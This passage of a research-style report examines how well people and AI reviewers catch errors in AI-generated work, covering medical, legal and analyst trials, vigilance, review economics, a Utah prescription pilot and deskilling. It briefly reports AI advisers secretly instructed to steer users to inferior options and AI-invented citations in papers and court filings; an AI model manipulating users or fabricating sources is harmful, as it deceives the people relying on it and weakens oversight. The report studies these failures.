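In the last case, the company only has to make sure that the model ran the test and reported the result accurately, which a simple program can confirm. It does not have to trust the model's judgement about dates. Proof checkers work on the same principle. If a record, a measurement or a test can settle part of a job, an AI reviewer is most useful when it finds and applies that evidence.

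Much work has no such evidence, so the reviewing model's independence has to be tested. A company can collect 200 errors that the writing model has made and 200 of similar difficulty from an unrelated model, then count how many of each the reviewer approves. If it approves 60 (30%) of the writing model's errors and 30 (15%) of the other model's, the gap is too large to be chance with samples of this size, and it suggests that the reviewer shares some of the writer's blind spots.

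The company also has to measure how often the reviewer accepts correct work. A reviewer that approves 30% of errors and 95% of correct outputs is useful even if it is not fully independent. One that approves 30% of both, like the strict reviewer in the two-version example, contributes nothing. The test results apply only to the two models and the kind of work tested, so the company needs to repeat the test when either model changes.

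The test can include only errors that somebody has already found. If the company relied on the reviewing model to find them, the sample would leave out the errors that the model misses, and the model would look better than it is. At least some of the errors have to come from failures in use, from measurements, or from people who examined the work without either model's help.

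## How often do people catch errors in AI-generated work?

People who look for errors without a model's help miss some too. How many they miss affects whether they can test an AI reviewer, and whether it makes sense to have them approve AI work at all. The share of errors they catch varies with how well they could do the task themselves, how rare the errors are and what they see before they decide.

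### People with AI against either one alone

Few experiments directly measure how often people catch AI errors. Many more compare three scores on the same task: a person working alone, the AI working alone, and a person who sees the AI's answer and has the final say. If the third score is higher than the AI's, people are correcting more errors than they introduce.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the experiments used different scales, they converted each difference to a common measure, Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction is

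g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores.

On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74% of people working alone, but ranked at about the 41st percentile when compared with the stronger of the two.

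It mattered a great deal which of the two was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One research team in the collection found both patterns with the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
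| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds could tell which of the AI's answers to reject. On the hotel reviews, people working alone did little better than chance, and accuracy was four percentage points lower when they worked with the AI than when the AI worked alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, human checking will add less and less as models become better than the people who check them.

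Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first collection. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI's score when it worked alone, so more than nine in ten can't show whether the person improved on the AI's work.

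Results varied widely around both averages, so neither predicts what will happen in a particular office. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pairs, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores. In an exploratory analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, which suggests having a person approve a finished answer may be one of the weaker ways to combine them.

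AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 study, so its own data also needed human review. The team checked 30 papers at each step and rightly describes this as a sanity check, because even if a check of 30 papers finds no mistakes, the true error rate could be almost 10%.

### Radiologists and a more accurate machine

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at why people gain so little from good AI. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Some readings came with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The combined opinion of five experienced specialists served as the correct diagnosis.

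The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. The AI's estimates improved their diagnoses when its confidence was very high and made them worse when its confidence was low. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their diagnoses.

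The radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated those estimates as independent evidence even though the AI was looking at the same X-ray they were. The first mistake cannot explain the result by itself. Agarwal and colleagues show that people who only underuse good advice still end up better off than with no advice.

Counting the same evidence twice can lead a radiologist to treat a healthy patient. For example, a disease affects one in five patients like the one being examined, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. The AI reports the same shadow. If the AI's report adds no other evidence, the chance should stay at 43%, but a radiologist who counts the shadow again gets odds of 9 to 4,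 or 69%.

A programmer who trusts the invoice function because its code is tidy can make the same mistake by treating an AI reviewer's approval of that tidiness as further evidence that it works.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. The AI in the experiment was a 2019 image classifier that gave only probabilities, so the exact figures may not apply to a chatbot. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials in which doctors used language models to diagnose or manage cases, and none showed that a doctor with the model reliably beats the model alone.

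### When the advice is wrong

An average score combines cases where a person was right to follow the machine with cases where they should have overruled it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) separates the two. 46 doctors answered 736 questions, first without help and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, the doctor switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. Because there were so few such cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

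The catch rate is lower than 64.6%, because that figure leaves out questions that the doctor and the model both got wrong. If doctors working alone would have correctly answered half of the questions the model got wrong, and they kept those correct answers 64.6% of the time after seeing the model's, they would catch about 32% of its errors. The doctors still did better with the model than without it, because it gave them far more right answers than wrong ones.

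Doctors who had been right resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, in which people treated the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first by themselves and then with an AI's estimate. The key question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI help, the pathologists switched their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Under time pressure, switches from right to wrong stayed at about 7% of assessments, but the resulting estimates seemed to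 be further from the truth.

The most encouraging result comes from a legal task with a clear list of things to check. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment, but only if the plaintiff's papers meet certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that checks each requirement and found that people caught most of its mistakes. On most requirements, people with the assistant did at least as well as the assistant alone. Reviewers have a much better chance of catching an error when they can compare a specific claim with a specific document than when they have to judge an overall impression.

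People do worst when they have no reason to suspect anything. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisers raised the share of people who preferred that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Depending on the adviser and the type of decision, 76% to 87% of the people they misled still called them helpful. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether people catch errors. However, few AI systems have instructions to mislead, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how often people miss ordinary mistakes.

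### Judgement calls that have no right answer

Much professional work involves choices in which no option is clearly wrong, so nobody can calculate a catch rate for it. Researchers can still measure how often people go along with the AI. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, measured this in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026.

Fifty analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their task was to estimate how much an advice programme had helped the members of a fictional farmers' cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it. The work included four choices, each between two defensible options, such as which measure of productivity to use. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent argued for that option honestly, and the analysts did not know about the coin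 flip.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

This doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted errors 86% of the time, because neither option was an error. An analyst with no strong view might sensibly take a competent colleague's suggestion. But *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the analysts switched sides 60% of the time even when they had already taken a position and the agent disagreed. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant in the planned analysis. In a separate analysis, though, the coin flips for the four earlier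 choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

The trial had only one task, with made-up data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. The agent also had instructions to take a side. Cornelißen reports that without those instructions, it still chose the same five options in 91% of test runs.

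These habits also affect training data. If analysts at hundreds of companies accept the same default choices from the same agent, their reports will carry human signatures but mostly reflect the agent's defaults. A developer who trains on those reports will get less independent human judgement than they would expect from the signatures. Checking for errors would not reveal the problem, because the reports may contain none.

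### Why a better machine can weaken review

Reviewers have less reason to keep looking when errors are rare, so one who finds two faults in every hundred outputs instead of ten may start to skim. If the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 40%, the error rate in the final work falls by only 40%, from 2% to 1.2%. If reviewers still caught 80% of errors, it would fall to 0.4%.

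A smaller improvement could make the final work worse. If the error rate falls only to 5% while the catch rate halves, 3% of outputs will contain an undetected error, compared with 2% before. If the machine's error rate falls to 2% or less, the final work would be no worse than before even if the reviewer stopped checking, provided that the remaining errors are no more serious.

Do people really miss more when errors are rare? In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures of other objects, and varied how often a tool was present:

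| Pictures with a tool | Catch rate | Tools missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 35 |
| 10% | 84% | 16 |
| 1% | 70% | 3 |

The catch rate fell as tools became rarer, but much too slowly to cancel out the benefit of having fewer tools to find. A fall from 80% to 40% would be much steeper. The effect also appears in professional work. In a later study that Wolfe co-wrote, radiologists missed 12% of breast cancers when half the scans showed cancer, and 30% when researchers mixed the same scans into an ordinary workload, where cancer is rare.

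When people expect few errors, they need stronger evidence before they report one. This partly explains why they miss errors, but it also means they raise fewer false alarms, which is a reasonable trade-off for some kinds of work.

Tiredness also makes errors harder to catch. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on close watching came from tasks in which very little happens, and reviewing a good model's work is increasingly like that. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention. On this account, a reviewer with nine other requests waiting will check the reliable machine's work least, because the same effort brings more reward elsewhere. That choice is sensible for each item, but it lets unexpected errors through.

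None of these experiments followed reviewers of AI-written text through an ordinary working week. Reviewers of text also have more clues to an error, such as a number that contradicts one on the next page, than people who see a picture for one second. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size in office work is still a guess.

### Reviewers at work

Evidence from workplaces is less precise than evidence from laboratory studies, but it shows pressures that those studies leave out. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang, two researchers in New Zealand, describe what they heard at an industry panel and in conversations with organisations. A report's author used to do about 80% of the work and its reviewer 20%. With generative AI, the author's share has fallen below 20%. Somebody who knows little about a subject can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30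 minutes, and an expert then has to spend hours reading and rewriting it.

Some reviewers cope by overlooking problems. Others burn out and leave, and Tate and Yang warn that their replacements may be junior colleagues who trust the output more and approve it faster. Their account is not a formal interview study and doesn't count how often any of this happens. But it identifies a problem that experiments usually miss, since the people who create the work can produce more of it without taking on the extra reviewing themselves.

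Vidmar (2026), in *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why*, reports that AI saves its users 11 hours a week, but that they spend 6.4 of those hours checking its work. Vidmar also reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. Like a low override rate, this figure alone cannot show whether users were still reading the requests.

Experienced users seem to oversee AI agents more selectively. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports usage data showing that they approved fewer individual steps than beginners but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. If they interrupt at the right moments, this could be better oversight than clicking through every request.

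Expertise also affects how people balance speed against care. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), researchers watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less.

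Outsiders can rarely see which errors get past reviewers, but they can spot invented citations because anyone can check whether a source exists. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, reported 100 invented citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers (about 1%) accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Each of the 51 papers had passed its own authors and several expert reviewers. By November 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI, of which *Mata v. Avianca* was one of the first.

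Neither count gives a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations authors and lawyers removed before submitting. The court figure also includes only cases in which a judge or an opponent noticed the invented citations. Conference reviewers concentrate on a paper's methods and rarely look up its references. It would be sensible to have a program look up every citation, so that reviewers can consider whether the cited work supports the claim.

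### What raises the catch rate

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that this works. It addresses a problem seen in the Anthropic trial, where the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. But the remedy is only partial, since many analysts who had taken a position gave it up when the agent disagreed. Reviewers may be less likely to abandon a written answer than a passing remark, because they have to explain the change.

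Whether people see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own may matter less for some tasks. One trial in *AI Consilium* compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion first with doctors who used it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources.

Committing first is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a small obstacle that makes people think before they accept an answer. Others include a delay before the AI's answer appears and a button the user has to press to see it. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) objects that many such measures rely on users knowing their own limits. For example, a ten-second delay will not lead someone to question the order of the day and month in a date if they don't know that Americans write the month first.

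A stronger version hides the AI's answer from the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that a model was unsure about, 76 of which the model got wrong. Seeing the model's two leading answers helped people considerably on the questions the model had got right but made no meaningful difference on those it had got wrong. This pattern did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. For the invoice function, the company could ask an accountant what date 03/04/2026 means on a French invoice and have a program compare the reply with the function's output. The accountant would not need to see the code or know that an AI wrote it.

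Planting errors can keep reviewers alert as well as show how many errors they catch. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Planting errors all day takes more work. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 outputs contain a real error. A company would have to add about 100 faulty outputs to raise the error rate to 10%. If the catch rate then rose from 70% to 84%, as in Wolfe's table, reviewers would catch one or two more real errors for every 100 extra outputs they read.

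Reviewing work in smaller batches probably helps too. The best-known evidence for code is a 2006 study by a firm that sells review software, covering about 2,500 reviews at the technology company Cisco. Reviewers found fewer faults per line in large changes, and the firm recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time. However, the study counted only the faults that reviewers found, so some of the large changes may have had fewer faults per line to begin with. An AI agent can easily split its work into small changes, but this does not help if the reviewer gets forty of them at once.

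### Explanations can help or mislead

Many developers try to help reviewers by having the AI explain its answers, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In their first collection of experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the second, people improved more over their unaided scores when the AI explained its answers, but this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, and the ones with explanations may have differed in other ways.

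Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* summarises an experiment in which explanations made AI recommendations less helpful. The researchers had 228 experienced evaluators judge entries to an innovation competition and compared their decisions with those of a panel of four experts. A plain recommendation to pass or reject brought the evaluators closer to the panel, but adding a written rationale removed the improvement. Evaluators who saw the rationale accepted the AI's rejections more readily, so they turned down more entries that the experts thought were worth pursuing. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people checking facts also tended to rely too much on a model's verdict when it came with the model's confidence, or with evidence and reasoning.

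*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may reconcile these results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem. "This function reads the first number as the month" is useful because a reviewer who knows French invoices will see the mistake. "This function handles all common date formats reliably" sounds reassuring but gives the reviewer nothing to check. A citation helps only if the reviewer opens it, so a company could require the reviewer to mark the sentence that supports the claim.

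### Utah's staged prescriptions

A pilot in Utah has built a gradual reduction in review into its design. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using an AI system to write first-time prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, explains that it covers only mild to moderate acne and topical treatments, and that patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor. The stages below come from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

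| Stage | What doctors review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| After that | A doctor reviews a monthly sample of 10%, plus every side effect or case passed to a doctor | |

To reach the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at twelve months from launch and bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm the system causes. No results were available by early December 2026, and the last stage could not begin before the end of that month.

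The design's strengths are that it starts with full review, requires evidence before relaxing it, and covers a condition for which mistakes are rarely dangerous. But the doctors in the first stage approve prescriptions that the AI has written. If they see its choice before forming their own, they will sometimes agree out of deference, and a doctor who approved everything without looking would give the AI a perfect score. A better test would have at least some of the doctors prescribe from the photographs and medical history alone, then compare their prescriptions with the AI's.

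The samples are also small. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3%, and with 500 patients it could still be 0.6%. Suppose that in the last stage the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 contain a serious mistake. A random sample of 10% would miss all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Sampling can show that mistakes are becoming common, but it doesn't protect most patients.

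Utah is also trying to define meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state published on 24 November. A review would count as meaningful only if a licensed professional evaluated "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reached the patient. Only the first stage of the acne pilot would meet that definition. The draft is more precise than the rules Green criticised, but it doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must be able to find.

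### When review pays

The catch rate matters most when a company has to decide which work to review. Leaving aside legal duties, review is worth its cost when

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × H.

As before, p is the machine's error rate, r is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. L is the average loss the company avoids by catching an error, c is the cost of one review, and H is the average harm from spoiling a correct output.

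For the company with the invoice function, an undetected fault in a code change costs €2,000 on average and a review costs €30 in programmer time. The reviewer also spoils 2% of the correct changes, at an average cost of €500. With the current AI assistant, 5% of changes contain a fault and the reviewer catches 60% of them. With a better assistant, only 1% of changes contain a fault, and the catch rate falls to 40%. In the last column, the company uses the better assistant but reviews only the riskiest fifth of the changes, such as those that handle dates or money. Of these, 4% contain a fault, and the reviewer again catches 60% because faults are less rare.

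| Per review | Current assistant, all changes | Better assistant, all changes | Better assistant, riskiest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | €60.00 | €8.00 | €48.00 |
| Reviewer's time | €30.00 | €30.00 | €30.00 |
| Harm from wrong corrections | €9.50 | €9.90 | €9.60 |
| Net benefit | €20.50 | −€31.90 | €8.40 |

Reviewing every change makes sense with the current assistant but loses money with the better one. Reviewing only the risky changes is still worthwhile if the company can identify them, but it didn't know the invoice dates were a risk until they had gone wrong.

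Rare disasters greatly affect the answer. If one fault in fifty would cost €500,000, the average loss per fault rises to about €12,000, and it again pays to review every change by the better assistant. Review is worth less when an error would soon be found anyway. If customers would complain about a wrong date within a week, review saves only that week's damage and the cost of the correction.

Review also has benefits that are harder to measure in money. It may help people keep the skill to do the work themselves, and an error that a reviewer stops cannot become a training example. If the company's code goes into a public collection, some of the harm from a missed fault falls on other people, so the company will tend to review less than would be best for everyone.

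The company also has to know its error rate and catch rate, and both can change whenever it updates the assistant. In this example, the four-fifths of changes that it no longer reviews have a fault rate of 0.25%. With a catch rate of 60%, reviewing them would be worthwhile again if their fault rate rose above about 3.3%. The company will notice such a rise only if somebody keeps checking a random sample of these changes.

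## Does working with AI erode the skills that checking requires?

Whoever checks that sample has to be able to recognise a fault, perhaps after years of the assistant writing nearly all the code. The worry that people will lose this ability combines three claims. An expert may lose a skill through lack of practice. A beginner who leaves the work to AI may never acquire it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a paper on doctors' use of AI, calls this "never-skilling". And people used to instant answers may give up sooner without the tool, even on tasks they know how to do. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a trial with schoolchildren cannot show what happens to a doctor with 20 years' experience.

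### Experts who use AI regularly

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge these doctors, called endoscopists, partly by their detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the screen, and the centres then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations)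 to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

Anything else that changed between the two periods could also have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but 37% of patients' records lacked a reason for the examination, so the researchers could not fully check whether the two groups were alike. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

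Luck may also account for part of the fall. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, as one would expect if a run of good luck had ended. About two-thirds of the overall fall came from the five female endoscopists, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The detection rate was also puzzlingly low with the tool switched on. Pooled trials suggest that such tools raise the rate by about 8 percentage points, but in the Polish centres the rate with AI was only 25.3%. That is lower than the rate before the centres adopted the tool, although the difference could be chance. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that regular use of AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. If so, earlier trials may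 have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided detection had already declined.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over 28 years, and the fall could have come from looking less carefully on days without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused. The study had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, which might have helped to show which explanation was right. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these matter most for preventing cancer.

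Two other studies found no such decline. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in three phases. They worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

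| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the change from the first phase to the last runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, which would just exclude a fall as large as the Polish one. But the Norwegian measure leaves out small growths, so both results could be right if the Polish doctors mainly missed small ones. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the evidence about them is weaker.

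Pedersen and colleagues also note that they tested doctors after the AI had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the decline might be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Japanese results do not fit this explanation well. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors kept using AI in the other rooms. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports 53 endoscopists, nearly three times as many as in Poland. However, the doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss.

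On this evidence, experienced endoscopists seem unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill, though a small or temporary one is possible. The studies also cover only one visual skill, spotting growths on a screen, which these doctors kept using every day, with or without the tool. A programmer who hands whole tasks to an agent, by contrast, may go months without practising.

### Beginners who leave the work to AI

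The evidence that people learn less when AI does the work is stronger, because researchers can assign learners to use AI or not. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

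Developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.) Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Over half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so even experienced people can fail to learn in this way when they meet something new.

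Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the developer did | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
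| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix the code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Developers in the top three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than spending time on it.

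The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. The researchers also told the developers to finish as fast as they could, which gave them a reason to delegate to the AI. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so the result at least does not serve his employer's interests.

A larger trial took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with only their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a version designed to tutor them. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the students without AI:

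| Tool during practice | Practice problems solved | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gave hints without revealing the answer | 127% more | About the same |

Students who used the tutor avoided the harm but learned no more than those who worked alone, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. Success during practice was therefore a poor guide to learning in both AI groups. An employer who judges trainees by the work they produce with an assistant could likewise overestimate how much they have learned.

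### Study time across a whole platform

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined whether something similar to the results of trials in which researchers provide the AI has happened in ordinary study. It analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require the student to read and manipulate a graph on the screen.

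After ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In separate placement tests, students began to answer word problems faster when they were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. If they had become better at word problems, they should have been faster in both settings.

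The researchers then looked at whether students could still solve these problems in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer on a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 25% drop in the odds would lower an 80% chance of success to 75%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports a drop from about 80% to 60%, which would mean the odds fell by more than 60%.

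The estimate for supervised tests is much less precise than the size of the study suggests. It is based on 6,698 answers, and the confidence interval for the decline runs from 2% to 44%. The researchers also could not see whether any student used AI. Still, few explanations other than AI use would account for both a decline in performance on word problems under supervision and a large improvement without it.

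### When people learn from the AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found instead that students learned more when they could use AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool they liked. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without help.

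The time limit may explain much of the difference from the ALEKS results. Both groups in this experiment studied for about the same time, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and looking things up. A student at home who gets the answer from AI in ten seconds can stop studying. AI can therefore help students learn more per hour but also lead them to study for less time.

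How the students used AI also seems to have mattered. Most of those who used it asked it to explain things. The 9% who only had it do the work submitted better essays in the first session, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when they wrote without it. This fits the patterns Shen and Tamkin saw, although here too the students chose how to use AI.

Some people also improve through using AI at work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support staff at a software company whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats. Staff with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. During outages, those who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before it arrived. This remaining gain was larger among staff who had followed the suggestions more closely, so they seem to have learned from relying on the tool.

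The assistant was trained on the conversations of the company's best staff, so a newcomer who used it read good answers all day and decided whether to send each one. The newcomer also still handled the conversation and saw the customer's reaction immediately. A programmer who asks an agent for finished code doesn't get that practice or that feedback. However, data from the outages show only how fast people worked without suggestions, not whether they could tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

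Contractor and Reyes also mention a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues, in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. This may be because senior lawyers can see why the AI's draft is better than their own, while junior lawyers cannot yet judge it. If so, people learn most from AI when they already know a good deal, and the staff who most need to learn may gain least.

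### Giving up sooner

People can also do worse without AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people that looked for this effect after only 10 to 15 minutes of work with AI. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text, some with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and wrong answers did not affect their pay.

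| Trial | Solved after AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

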